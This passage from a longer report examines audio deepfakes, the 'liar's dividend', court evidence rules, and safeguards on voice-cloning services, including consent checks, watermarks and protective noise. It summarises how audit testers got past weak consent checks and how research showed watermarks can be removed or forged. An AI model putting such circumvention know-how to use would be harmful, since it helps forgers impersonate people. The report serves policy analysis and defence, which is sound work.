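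Early coverage of the Bass clip went beyond the evidence in both directions. On Friday morning the conservative site RedState ran a story about the mayor's silence, *Karen Bass Silent As Alleged Audio on Replacing Gardeners* (Weiss, 2026). Her denial was public by that afternoon, and a few hours without a statement is not evidence that the clip was real or fake. The local site MyNewsLA opened *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* by calling the clip "fake" in its own words, although the article's only basis for this was the mayor's statement.

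A careful reporter writing on 5 December could say that a 23-second clip of unknown origin had appeared on X, that Bass called it AI-generated, and that a man who shared it said AI sources had verified it. The reporter should also list the checks the newsroom had made and those it could not make. The reporter would ask Alle which programs he had used, on which file, and what scores they had given, and would ask the mayor's office whether Bass had recently discussed the University of California in a meeting that somebody might have recorded.

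"Verified" and "debunked" would both be premature, and so would "leaked", which implies that a real conversation took place.

If a firm finding comes later, the newsroom should give it as much prominence as the original story. Nine months after the Pikesville clip appeared, and six months after the arrest, the BBC reported that Malone had just spoken to a friend who still didn't know the clip was fake.

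## A genuine interview called a possible fake: Elon Musk's statements in the Tesla lawsuit

The Pikesville and Bass clips appeared without a known history, so it was reasonable to doubt them. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers raised a similar doubt about a video of Elon Musk that had been on YouTube for almost seven years. Musk had made the remarks on stage, in front of an audience and two prominent journalists.

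### Tesla's argument and the judge's answer

Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. His family sued the company in California and cited Musk's public claims about the system. Musk made one of these claims at the 2016 Code Conference near Los Angeles, while taking questions after an interview with the journalists Walt Mossberg and Kara Swisher. He said two Tesla models could already "drive autonomously with greater safety than a person", as Michigan Public (2023) reported.

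The family's lawyers wanted to question Musk under oath in a pretrial deposition, but Tesla objected. According to The Daily Beast, the company argued that Musk could not recall making the remarks and that he was the subject of many deepfake videos and audio recordings. Tesla also maintained that Huang had ignored the car's warnings and was playing a video game when it crashed.

Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that the conference video was genuine but did not claim it was fake, a position that is easier to defend. Anyone who alleges forgery has to say which words are false, and Mossberg, Swisher or a member of the audience could contradict them. Declining to confirm avoids that risk, yet the other side still has to spend time proving something that nobody has denied.

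Proof that the interview was genuine was easy to find. Gizmodo pointed out that the YouTube upload was older than the word "deepfake", that journalists on the stage and in the crowd had heard Musk speak, and that articles about the event were still online. The upload date is especially useful because convincing fake videos of famous people were not yet common in 2016. However, it helps authenticate only the copy that YouTube has held since then. If a lawyer offered a different copy, someone would need to compare it with YouTube's.

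On 26 April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker of the Santa Clara Superior Court tentatively ordered Musk's deposition and called Tesla's argument "deeply troubling". She wrote that the argument would let Musk and others in his position say whatever they liked in public, then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake", as SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted her. The three-hour deposition was to cover statements Musk had made since 2014. He might also have to authenticate a 2016 promotional video that exaggerated what Autopilot could do, according to Fortune (2023).

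A deposition is a good answer to this kind of evasion. If Musk denied the remarks under oath, he would contradict a room full of witnesses and risk a perjury charge. If he said he could not remember, the family's lawyers could play the video and ask whether he was the man on the stage.

Tesla settled with Huang's family on confidential terms in April 2024, just before the trial began, so no jury had to decide whether the video was genuine. Pennypacker's response is often quoted, but it came in a trial judge's tentative order about a deposition, which does not bind other courts.

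### How the liar's dividend works

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described the liar's dividend in a 2019 article on deepfakes. Their argument assumes that fakes are good enough to make a denial believable, and that the public knows this. It also assumes that the audience cannot or will not check the particular recording, and that the speaker expects to lose less by lying than by admitting the truth. Campaigns to warn people about deepfakes therefore help liars, because they make more people aware of how convincing fakes can be.

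The Code Conference video was easy to check, which is why Tesla's argument won so little sympathy. But the argument still helped the company somewhat, because the family's lawyers had to answer it in court. Someone with less money than the plaintiffs in a large injury case might have given up on using the recording.

False denials also make true ones less believable. Suppose 100 people face a fake recording of themselves and another 100 face a genuine one. Everyone in the first group denies it, and so do 20 people in the second. The chance that a denied recording is fake is then

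100 / (100 + 20) = 83%

If 80 of the people in the second group deny it, the chance falls to 100 / 180, or 56%. The real numbers are unknown, and genuine recordings are far more common than fakes, but whatever the numbers are, false denials make true ones harder to believe. Eric Eiswert, the Pikesville principal, told the truth about his recording, and many people took it for an excuse.

### Experiments on politicians' denials

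The best evidence that the dividend exists comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned about one of four real scandals involving politicians. The researchers wrote different responses attributed to the politician, randomly assigned participants to them, and then measured support for the politician.

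Some of the responses falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. They either created uncertainty by suggesting that people could no longer know what was true, or rallied the politician's core supporters against opponents who were supposedly behind the story. For comparison, other participants saw the politician apologise or say nothing.

Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. They even worked on voters from the other party, according to *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a summary by the research network EGAP. The claims did not reduce participants' general trust in the media. In a further experiment, a fact-check could remove the benefit.

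The effect depended on how participants learned about the scandal. False claims helped politicians when participants had read about it, but were largely ineffective when they had watched a video of it. All five experiments used text, with 11,820 participants, while only two also used video, with 3,467. If people's answers varied equally in both groups, the random error in the video estimate would be larger by a factor of

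√(11,820 / 3,467) = 1.85

So the experiments could more easily have missed a small benefit from calling a video fake than from calling a written report fake. Even so, politicians apparently gain much less from making that claim about a video than about a newspaper report.

None of the experiments used audio alone, so they can't show how well a denial works against it. A denial might work better against audio than against video, because listeners hear the person's voice but can't see a face or a room. Many people also never play a disputed clip and only read an article that quotes it. For them the scandal is a text report, and false denials worked against text reports in the experiments.

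The result for video may not have lasted either. When Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) explained their findings to general readers, they said deepfake claims were "currently" weak against video. The original study's participants answered before cheap cloning services were widely known. Directly testing in 2026 how well a politician's denial works against an audio clip would be much more useful than extrapolating from these results.

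Some later research tests whether people doubt recordings that nobody has denied. In the Florida State University experiment described by Legal Theory Blog, people tended to accept synthetic audio as genuine, which suggests that they were not yet suspicious by default. But listeners in the study by Lavan and colleagues rejected more real voices after hearing them mixed with good clones, so exposure to fakes may make people more suspicious. The dividend comes from a speaker denying a recording, which did not happen in either study.

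### The Hur interview: withholding a recording because of deepfakes

The American government has cited the existence of deepfakes as a reason not to release a genuine recording. In October 2023 Robert Hur, a special counsel, interviewed President Joe Biden as part of an investigation into classified documents. Hur concluded that Biden's memory lapses in the interview would make it harder to prove he had acted wilfully. A transcript became public in March 2024, but Biden claimed executive privilege over the audio, and several groups sued to obtain it.

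In a court filing on 31 May 2024, the Justice Department gave deepfakes as one of its reasons for refusing to release the recording, arguing that somebody could alter the file and pass off the result as authentic. Bradley Weinsheimer, a senior official, added that publication would make it far more likely that forgers "could pass off a deepfake as the authentic recording", according to Fox News. As long as everyone knows the audio is secret, people have a reason to distrust any clip presented as the recording, and publication would remove that reason.

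Fortune (2024) reported that the department admitted it could not stop people from misusing AI before that year's election. According to PBS News, Mike Howell of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative group that was suing for the recording, called the argument a "red herring" and accused the department of protecting Biden.

Keeping the recording secret did not prevent a fake. A week after the filing, Cercone (2024), in *Joe Biden-Robert Hur interview audio wasn’t leaked; it’s a deepfake*, reported that audio was circulating online as a leak of the interview. The Justice Department and outside experts said it was fake. The department's reasoning held up in one respect, because nobody had released the audio and that was a warning sign. But the public had no original to compare with the clip and had to rely on the department, which had a stake in the dispute.

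R Street Institute's *Potential for AI Deepfakes Tomorrow Does Not Justify Government Secrecy Today* warns that officials could use the same reasoning to keep other records from the public. The objection is strong because forgers can imitate almost any official whose voice is on record. Withholding one interview also deprives them of little material, since a president's speeches already provide hundreds of hours of audio.

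The case for publishing an official recording is that anyone can check a suspicious clip against it. A transcript allows some of the same checks, such as whether a fake Biden says something the real one didn't. But the argument over the Hur interview was mainly about how Biden spoke, and the department acknowledged that its transcript did not always include repeated words or fillers such as "um". Somebody could have used a clone of his voice to read the transcript exactly, with ten seconds of silence added before a date, and only the original recording could have exposed the fake.

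Publishing the official audio also has risks. A forger can take a real passage and change one answer, and many people who hear the result on social media will never look for the original. The release also gives the forger a sample of Biden in that room, with those microphones, which is better material for an insertion than a speech at a rally. On balance, these risks are stronger reasons to publish a complete copy where people can easily find it, and perhaps to sign it digitally, than to publish nothing.

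Axios obtained the audio and published it in May 2025. Listeners could now hear Biden's long pauses, and anyone checking a suspicious clip no longer had to rely on the government's account. A separate dispute continues over recordings of Biden's conversations with his biographer in 2016 and 2017. In May 2026 he sued the Justice Department, by then under his successor, to block their release, according to Axios' *Biden files lawsuit in bid to block DOJ audio interview release* (2026).

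The deepfake argument has also come up again, as someone quoted by the Associated Press in 2024 predicted. When two bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms advanced in Congress in 2026, the judiciary's policymaking body opposed them and cited deepfakes, according to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*.

### How a recording gets into evidence

The Tesla lawsuit was in a California court, which has its own evidence code, but debate about deepfakes usually refers to the federal rules. Under Rule 901(a), the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that a recording is genuine, and the jury decides whether it is. National Law Review lists three common ways to meet this standard: a witness who knows what the item is, a comparison with an item already shown to be genuine, or distinctive characteristics of the item itself. The provision about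 familiar voices is Rule 901(b)(5).

Under these rules, Tesla's refusal to confirm the Code Conference video probably would not have kept it from a jury. Swisher could have testified that she was there, that the voice was Musk's and that the video matched her memory.

Such a low standard admits good fakes as easily as genuine recordings, but it also prevents a party from blocking a recording just by refusing to vouch for it.

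A lawyer who fails to keep a recording out of evidence can still tell the jury not to trust it. Furman, who chairs the federal rules committee, reports two cases in which courts limited this tactic. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court agreed that a defendant could not show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had nothing connecting the demonstration to the messages in his case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, and the court then reversed the judgment.

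Courts do not always stop such claims. Audrey Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a trial in which the defence asked a government agent whether AI might have manipulated a video. The judge allowed the question even though the defence lawyer could offer no support for the theory. Mitchell argues that judges could use an existing rule of professional conduct that forbids lawyers from raising issues without a basis in law and fact.

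Canadian courts have faced the same tactic. According to Lee, an Ontario court accepted in *R. v. Medow* (2025) that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

### Fabricated testimony: Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the evidence really was fake. The plaintiffs submitted a video that appeared to show testimony from a real person, who also appeared in a genuine exhibit. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice in the video was monotonous and disjointed, the face was blurry and showed little emotion, and the expressions repeated every few seconds with a twitch. She concluded it was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected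 AI but not proved it, and she refused.

Judges Pennypacker and Kolakowski reached opposite conclusions about their recordings, but their reasons are compatible. Tesla gave Pennypacker a general argument about Musk and deepfakes that would apply equally to every recording of him, whereas Kolakowski had a file with specific faults. Both judges relied on powers they already had.

However, the Mendones video was a crude fake, so it is weak evidence that judges will notice a good one. A flat voice is also a poor sign of a fake, because software can now produce expressive speech and a nervous witness may sound flat when reading from notes.

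A fabrication got much further in a federal case in Texas described in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a person was charged because of it. The government later dropped the case without explaining why on the docket. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI, so the case is weak evidence about deepfakes in particular, but it shows that existing checks can fail to catch a false recording before someone is charged.

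### Proposed Rules 901(c) and 707

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted two rules on AI, but neither is in force as of December 2026. One of them, draft Rule 901(c), would first require the challenger to offer evidence of fabrication. Tesla's argument would fail at that step, because how often people fake Musk's voice is not evidence about this video. The challenger would also normally have to give notice before trial, so a lawyer could not surprise the other side with the claim at trial.

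Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge. According to Brinsa, the list includes unusual metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, unexplained edits, compression artefacts and a missing original file. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight items concern what a person can see or hear in the recording.

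This emphasis on history fits the Pikesville case, where account records and a private recording identified the forger. But it could make genuine interviews easier to challenge, because broadcasters edit and compress almost everything they publish, and many do not keep the original files. If judges treated each of these facts as enough for a challenge, a company in Tesla's position could complain about cuts and compression instead of arguing vaguely about deepfakes, and it could do so against most published interviews. A judge would need to ask whether the edits are unusual for a recording of that kind.

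Draft Rule 707 instead covers AI output offered as if it were an expert's opinion, such as a detector's score for a disputed interview. If a party showed a jury the score without an expert to explain it, the rule would require proof that the method is reliable and was applied reliably in the case. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether the system has been tested in circumstances similar to those of the case. That would be hard to show for many detectors if the recording were a forty-minute interview with one synthetic sentence.

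Rule 707 has come closer to adoption than Rule 901(c), but it has stalled. According to Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. It drew more than 70 written comments, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft and decided to consult technology experts before publishing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect.

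Rule 901(c) has never gone out for public comment. The committee discussed deepfakes with a panel of experts in Boston on 15 October 2026, when the rule was still an unapproved working draft.

### Who wants new rules

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a law professor, proposed an early version of Rule 901(c). Grimm told Law360 in 2024 that courts had always seen fake evidence, "but never fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly". Grossman and Grimm (2025) argue in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* that judges and juries will struggle to tell real evidence from fake. Wexler and colleagues propose a smaller change, inserting the word "may" in the existing rule.

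Two members of the Boston panel came from companies that make AI models. Shira Anderson of OpenAI did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future, and Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot tell media made by recent models from genuine media. Brinsa points out that both work on systems for labelling the origin of media, so their employers have an interest in courts relying on such labels. Their view of detection is still plausible, since AI companies have little to gain by admitting that nobody can reliably identify their products' output.

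Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks that American evidence rules are mostly adequate and that courts can already deter and detect forgeries, including those made with AI. His article, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), identifies one gap: no rule squarely prevents a non-expert witness from relaying ChatGPT's output to a jury. In a dispute over an interview, that witness might say that a chatbot had analysed the recording and labelled it genuine.

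The Justice Department also prefers the existing rules. It argued in a letter that Rule 707 "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagree. They told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

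The survey of federal judges that persuaded the committee to wait on deepfakes had a 45% response rate, so more than 1,100 judges did not answer. It also left out state courts, where the Tesla and Mendones cases took place. It is good evidence only that deepfake disputes were rare in federal courts by early 2026.

Cost is another reason for caution. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* warns that requiring a forensic investigation of every disputed voicemail could severely slow the courts and would hurt people who can't afford experts. Requiring some evidence before an inquiry protects a person of modest means who has a genuine recording and a wealthy opponent. It could also hurt someone like Eiswert, who knows that a recording is fake but has no laboratory report to prove it. The draft of Rule 901(c) does not specify whether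 his sworn statement that he never said the words would be enough to start an inquiry. If it is, an honest victim can get a hearing without paying an expert. A liar can also get one, but must risk a perjury charge to do so.

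## Consent checks and watermarks: the Consumer Reports audit of voice-cloning services

Voice-cloning companies can act before a clone reaches a court or newsroom, by refusing to copy a voice without the speaker's permission or by watermarking everything their software generates. In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six cloning services, four of which took the customer's word that the speaker had agreed.

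### The audit

Consumer Reports' announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, is brief, but Brookman (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee a fuller account in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. The researchers picked six companies with free or cheap tools and a range of safeguards. They then tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice on each service, using publicly available audio.

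| Service | Consent check in March 2025 | Could a customer open an account with only a name or email? |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar statement | No |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes |
| Descript | Spoken statement | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Spoken phrase or live recording | No |

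Accounts of Resemble AI's check differ. Brookman writes that the customer had to speak a specific phrase, while NBC Miami reports that the service required only a live recording and that Consumer Reports easily got around this. NBC Miami considers Descript's spoken statement the only safeguard among the six services that was somewhat effective. According to IT Brew (2025), Consumer Reports thought a determined customer could get past it too.

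The researchers deliberately chose companies with different practices, so four out of six is not an estimate for the whole industry. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the audit relied partly on companies' self-reports, and that some companies never replied. The practical test is stronger evidence than the self-reports, because a company cannot have had a working consent check if a researcher cloned a colleague from public audio by ticking a box.

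The last column of the table matters after a fake has spread. In the Pikesville case, police identified the maker partly through a paid cloning account. Descript had the best consent check of the six, but it asked for very little information that would help investigators find a customer who got past the check. Consumer Reports recommended that companies collect credit card details as well as names and emails.

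It also wanted them to watermark their output, offer a tool that detects the watermark, block clones of influential people, and refuse scripts that contain phrases common in scams. The last two measures would do little to protect Ruth Hallam, the invented engineer, because she isn't famous and "We knew the north gate was cracked" doesn't resemble a scam script.

One company, apparently ElevenLabs, responded to the audit by listing safeguards it already had, including customer screening and a system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update. That system would have been very unlikely to cover Eric Eiswert, the Pikesville principal.

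### Changes at Speechify

Speechify has since replaced stated consent with spoken consent for software developers who use its cloning service. Until September 2026, a developer's program sent the speaker's name and email address as proof of agreement. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* sets out the new procedure:

1. The program asks Speechify for a phrase, which works once and soon expires.
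2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud.
3. Speechify transcribes the recording and compares it with the phrase.
4. It also compares the voice with the sample to be cloned, and refuses if they differ.

The company switched off the old method on 23 September 2026. It gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unverified cloning "a safety liability". However, voices that customers had already cloned under the old rule still work.

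The fourth step closed a gap that had let an account holder read the phrase on behalf of someone else, according to Speechify's *API*. That person may not have agreed to the request or even known about it.

The change applies to developers, not to Speechify's consumer products. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes tests of those products in July. The testers found that one step asked the speaker to read a script but did not check what the speaker read. They cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, and had a clone of Joe Biden's voice repeat the message of a fraudulent robocall that New Hampshire voters received in 2024.

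The complaint is advocacy and predates the September change, but it is a useful warning against counting safeguards without confirming that they work. A consumer who saw the script would reasonably have assumed that the software was checking the answer.

### What a spoken consent check establishes

Google's check resembles Speechify's new one. To clone a voice with Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, the customer supplies a reference sample and a recording of the voice's owner giving consent. Constantin reports that Google checks that the two voices match before it creates the clone. Microsoft's personal voice feature similarly requires a recording in which the speaker acknowledges that a particular customer will create and use the voice. The speaker must do this in the language of the training recordings.

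Software usually compares voices by computing a speaker embedding for each recording and accepting the pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more people who merely sound alike, but also more genuine speakers who have a cold or a poor microphone. When the check works, it shows that a voice very similar to the one in the sample spoke the words of consent. This is much stronger evidence than a ticked box, and it stops the easiest misuse, in which a customer uploads a stranger's interview and promises that the stranger agreed.

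If the consent sentence is always the same, someone could submit an old recording of it. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, a post about designing such a check, therefore recommends a new sentence for each request. The post acknowledges that this is "not foolproof", since the consent recording could itself be synthetic. Comparing voices offers limited protection against synthetic consent, because a good clone is designed to match its speaker. The Czech forensic examiner in the study by Malinka and colleagues had the same difficulty.

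Even genuine consent may not cover what a clone is later used to say. Suppose Hallam records Google's consent statement so that a station can dub her interview into Welsh. Unless the company asks her about each script, someone could use the same clone to voice an admission she never made. According to its documentation, Google keeps a stored voice for a year after its last use. Temporary voice keys expire after seven days. A time limit reduces the risk from a forgotten clone, but it doesn't prevent someone from using a clone to read an unauthorised script before the limit is reached.

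The check also excludes people who have lost their speech, who are among those with the best reason to want a clone. Old recordings could supply the voice, but these people can't read out a new phrase to show consent. A company that wants to serve them needs another way to verify permission, such as a supervised appointment, and must keep forgers from exploiting that exception.

Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* advertises the whole voice-cloning process as a "secure, consent-based workflow". *Gemini 3.8* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Google did not offer voice cloning in Europe at launch.

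### Models that run on somebody else's computer

All these checks run on a company's servers. Google can refuse to create a voice because the customer has to create it on Google's servers. With an open-weight model, the customer downloads the trained model and runs it on their own computer, so no company can refuse the request. A developer can build a consent step into the software that runs the model, but the customer can run the model with different software.

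Copies of the VibeVoice code remained in circulation after Microsoft withdrew it, which showed how little a company can do after release. A licence can forbid cloning without consent, and may help a victim in court once the forger has been identified, but it does not prevent the cloning.

According to Claburn, Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports audit, acknowledged that open-source software complicates matters but thought it was still worth pressing American companies to do better. That seems right, because many people who might misuse a website would not bother to install a model. Such pressure is likely to have much less effect on determined forgers.

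### How an audio watermark works

A consent check happens before a company makes a clone, while a watermark stays in the audio the clone produces. The simplest kind of watermark is a very quiet secret pattern that the company adds to the sound. The company's detector multiplies the recording by the same pattern, number by number, and adds up the results.

Suppose a second of audio consists of 16,000 numbers with a typical size of 1, and the pattern is a random series of pluses and minuses with a strength of 0.05. In a recording without the watermark, the products mostly cancel out. The total varies around zero with a typical spread of

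√16,000 = 126

The watermark shifts the total by

16,000 × 0.05 = 800

which is about 6.3 times the spread. If the detector requires a total of at least four spreads, it will wrongly flag about one unwatermarked second in 31,600 and miss about 1% of watermarked ones.

Compression weakens a watermark because it discards sounds that people barely notice, and a good watermark is one of those sounds. If compression halved the strength of the pattern, the shift would fall to 3.2 spreads and the detector would find only about 20% of the watermarked seconds. Using four seconds of audio instead of one would restore the original margin, since the shift grows in proportion to the length of the recording while the spread grows only with its square root. Real watermarks are more elaborate, but making them quieter still makes them less durable.

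*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, an openly documented method from Meta that replaces the fixed pattern with two neural networks. One network generates a faint signal to add to the speech, fitted to parts of the sound where people are less likely to hear it. The other detects that signal. The researchers trained the two together and altered the audio in between, for example by filtering or compressing it, so that the first network learned to make marks the second could still detect.

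The detector gives a separate score to each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio, so in an interview such as Hallam's, AudioSeal could locate the start and end of the one synthetic sentence. The watermark can also carry a 16-bit message, enough to distinguish 65,536 models or versions.

But it would find the sentence only if the forger's software had used AudioSeal. Each detector looks for its own kind of mark.

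Google announced in *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* in April 2026 that it watermarks all speech from that model with SynthID, and Constantin reports the same of Google's audio models generally. When Google DeepMind introduced SynthID for music in 2023, it described converting the sound into a spectrogram, adding the watermark there and converting the result back. It designed the watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. Google may since have changed the method for speech. Outsiders can test AudioSeal more thoroughly than SynthID because Meta published its code and trained networks, although publication also helps attackers.

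### How well watermarks survive

In the most comprehensive test, *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine watermarking methods from public code and subjected them to 22 types of distortion in 109 settings, using three collections of audio. None of the methods survived all the distortions, which included ordinary signal processing, playback through the air and changes made by AI software.

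A watermark that fails the test may still survive an upload, because a method can fail on one severe distortion that an interview would never undergo. A newsroom needs to know how often the mark survives a messaging app followed by a social network, with a reasonable limit on false alarms. A score averaged over 109 settings would not show this.

Watermarks are harder to protect against deliberate removal than against accidental damage. O'Reilly, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, found that an attacker could remove leading speech watermarks with little loss of quality and without knowing which watermarking method had been used. They attribute this weakness to adding the watermark to finished speech. Because the watermark is separate from the words and the voice, a process that preserves those may remove it.

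Someone can also forge a watermark, making a genuine recording appear AI-generated. *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested three watermarking methods against 15 kinds of alteration and examined both false and missing watermarks. A politician could use a false watermark to dismiss a genuine interview, since "the detector found an AI watermark" sounds much more conclusive than a bare denial. A company can reduce this risk by keeping its embedding software private, which isn't possible with a fully open method.

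A genuine watermark is good evidence that a particular program generated some of the sound, but the checker still has to find out which part, and whether the publisher disclosed it. An authorised clone of Hallam reading her own answers would carry a watermark, and so might a genuine interview whose producer used a synthetic voice for the introduction.

### Why a missing watermark says little

Suppose a newsroom has 100 fake recordings and 100 genuine ones. Forgers made 40 of the fakes with services that watermark their output, and the detectors still find the mark in 36 of those. If there are no false alarms, 164 recordings show no watermark, of which 64 are fake. The chance that an unmarked recording is fake is therefore

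64 / 164 = 39%

The chance that the recording was fake was 50% before the test, so the result changed it only a little. Even that small change requires the newsroom to have access to every relevant detector. If it can test only for SynthID, and Google's models account for ten of the 100 fakes, finding no mark reduces the chance from 50% to no less than 90 / 190, or 47%.

A genuine interview recorded with an ordinary microphone has no watermark, but neither does an impressionist's imitation, an answer moved to another part of the interview, or speech from a cloning model run at home. A station therefore needs positive evidence of an interview's origin to show that it is genuine. A signature made at the time of recording can help supply that evidence.

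### Protective noise

Some researchers have tried to protect the reference sample instead. AntiFake (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) makes small changes to recordings before the speaker publishes them. Listeners still recognise the speaker, but the recording's speaker embedding moves towards another person's, so a cloning system that relies on the embedding produces the wrong voice.

The researchers tested AntiFake on five speech synthesis systems and reported a protection rate above 95%, including on systems whose inner workings the software could not access. They also tested its usability with 24 people. However, the synthesis systems were those available in 2023. Models such as Voxtral TTS now work directly from the voice sample without first computing a description of the speaker, so AntiFake may not protect as well against them.

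*De-AntiFake* (2025), by Fan, Chen and colleagues, showed that processing a protected recording could neutralise much of the added noise. Earlier clean-up methods left some distortion that still interfered with cloning, but the paper's own method left less. A forger can also wait for better tools after the speaker has chosen a protection and published the recording.

Protecting a new speech also does little for a minister whose earlier speeches are already online. Eiswert's case shows that even a careful private person can't control every recording of their voice.

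Protective noise could also interfere with authentication. It works by causing software to misidentify the speaker, and a forensic examiner may later want to compare a disputed interview with the protected recording. A broadcaster who uses such noise should keep an unaltered original.

### Teaching a model to forget a speaker

A developer can also change the cloning model itself. Deleting a person's recordings from the training data would not be enough, because a zero-shot model can copy voices that were not in its training data. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to read the script in a varying, unrelated voice when given a sample of a protected speaker, while still cloning everyone else as before.

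MIT Technology Review reported that in their main test, the model's output became more than 75% less similar to the protected speakers and about 2.8% less similar to other speakers. The method needed about five minutes of audio for each protected person.

Unlike a consent check, this protection stays with the model when somebody downloads it. But further training might undo it, and copies downloaded earlier would not change. Every other developer would have to do the same work, and Hallam would have to give each of them five minutes of her voice even though she is worried about cloning. The method therefore makes most sense for a few people at high risk, on services that many others use.

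### Marking and disclosure under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies a speech system to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can read and detect. The marking must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost. A person or organisation that uses the system to create a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. If a radio station in Ireland broadcast an authorised clone of Hallam, the supplier would have to mark the audio and the station would have to tell its listeners.

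These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement. On that timetable, the extension ended three days before 5 December. A recording made in November could lawfully lack a mark if it came from an older system, and the requirement does not add marks to recordings made years ago.

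The Act's general exemption for open-source software does not cover Article 50, so an open model's supplier can have a duty to mark its output. That duty is harder to enforce once people run modified copies. The Act's definition of a user with disclosure duties also excludes personal, non-professional activity, so someone who faked a colleague's voice out of spite might escape the disclosure rule, although defamation, harassment or fraud law could still apply.

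The Act relaxes the disclosure requirement for evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work but doesn't remove it. A comedian can acknowledge the clone in a way that doesn't spoil the performance. That is a sensible compromise for a broadcast, but clips get shared without the label. A station could label a sketch properly at the start of the programme, and twenty seconds of it could still appear unlabelled on social media the next day.

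### Rights in a voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name and likeness. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, describes it as protecting people from strangers who clone their voices and profit from them. The Act covers simulated voices that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person. It can also apply to the supplier of a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. The provider of a general speech service would presumably argue that its tool's primary purposes are narration and dubbing.

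The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify's practices violate the Tennessee law, digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington, and the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC Act may be simpler for regulators to use, because they would have to show only that a company sold a dangerous tool without reasonable precautions or misled customers about its safeguards, not who owns a voice. Gedye made a similar argument about some of the services in the 2025 audit. Both arguments come from campaigners, and a court might disagree.

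In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to give everyone, not just performers, the right to object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. Protection would continue for 50 years after death, with an exception for parody and satire. The planned starting date was 31 March 2026, but anyone with a claim would need to check whether and in what form parliament enacted the proposal.

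In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would give people a national property right over AI-generated replicas of themselves and set up a system for taking down unauthorised ones (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). It was still a bill when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it in May 2025.

### Satire, news and enforcement

A property right in a voice could also restrict people who use an imitation honestly. A satirist needs the audience to recognise the politician being imitated, and a reporter explaining the Pikesville case may need to play a few seconds of the clone. The Tennessee law makes exceptions for news, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. A small publisher could rely on these exceptions at trial, but may remove a lawful sketch rather than pay a lawyer to defend it.

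Takedown systems could be misused to remove genuine interviews. Suppose a minister regrets an answer and tells a video platform that the recording is an unauthorised replica. The platform has no interviewer to question and faces possible liability if it leaves a fake online, so removing the clip is the cautious choice. The minister then gets the liar's dividend without having to persuade a judge or even the public that the recording is fake. A law could reduce this risk by penalising false notices and giving the publisher a quick way to reply with the original file and the interviewer's account.

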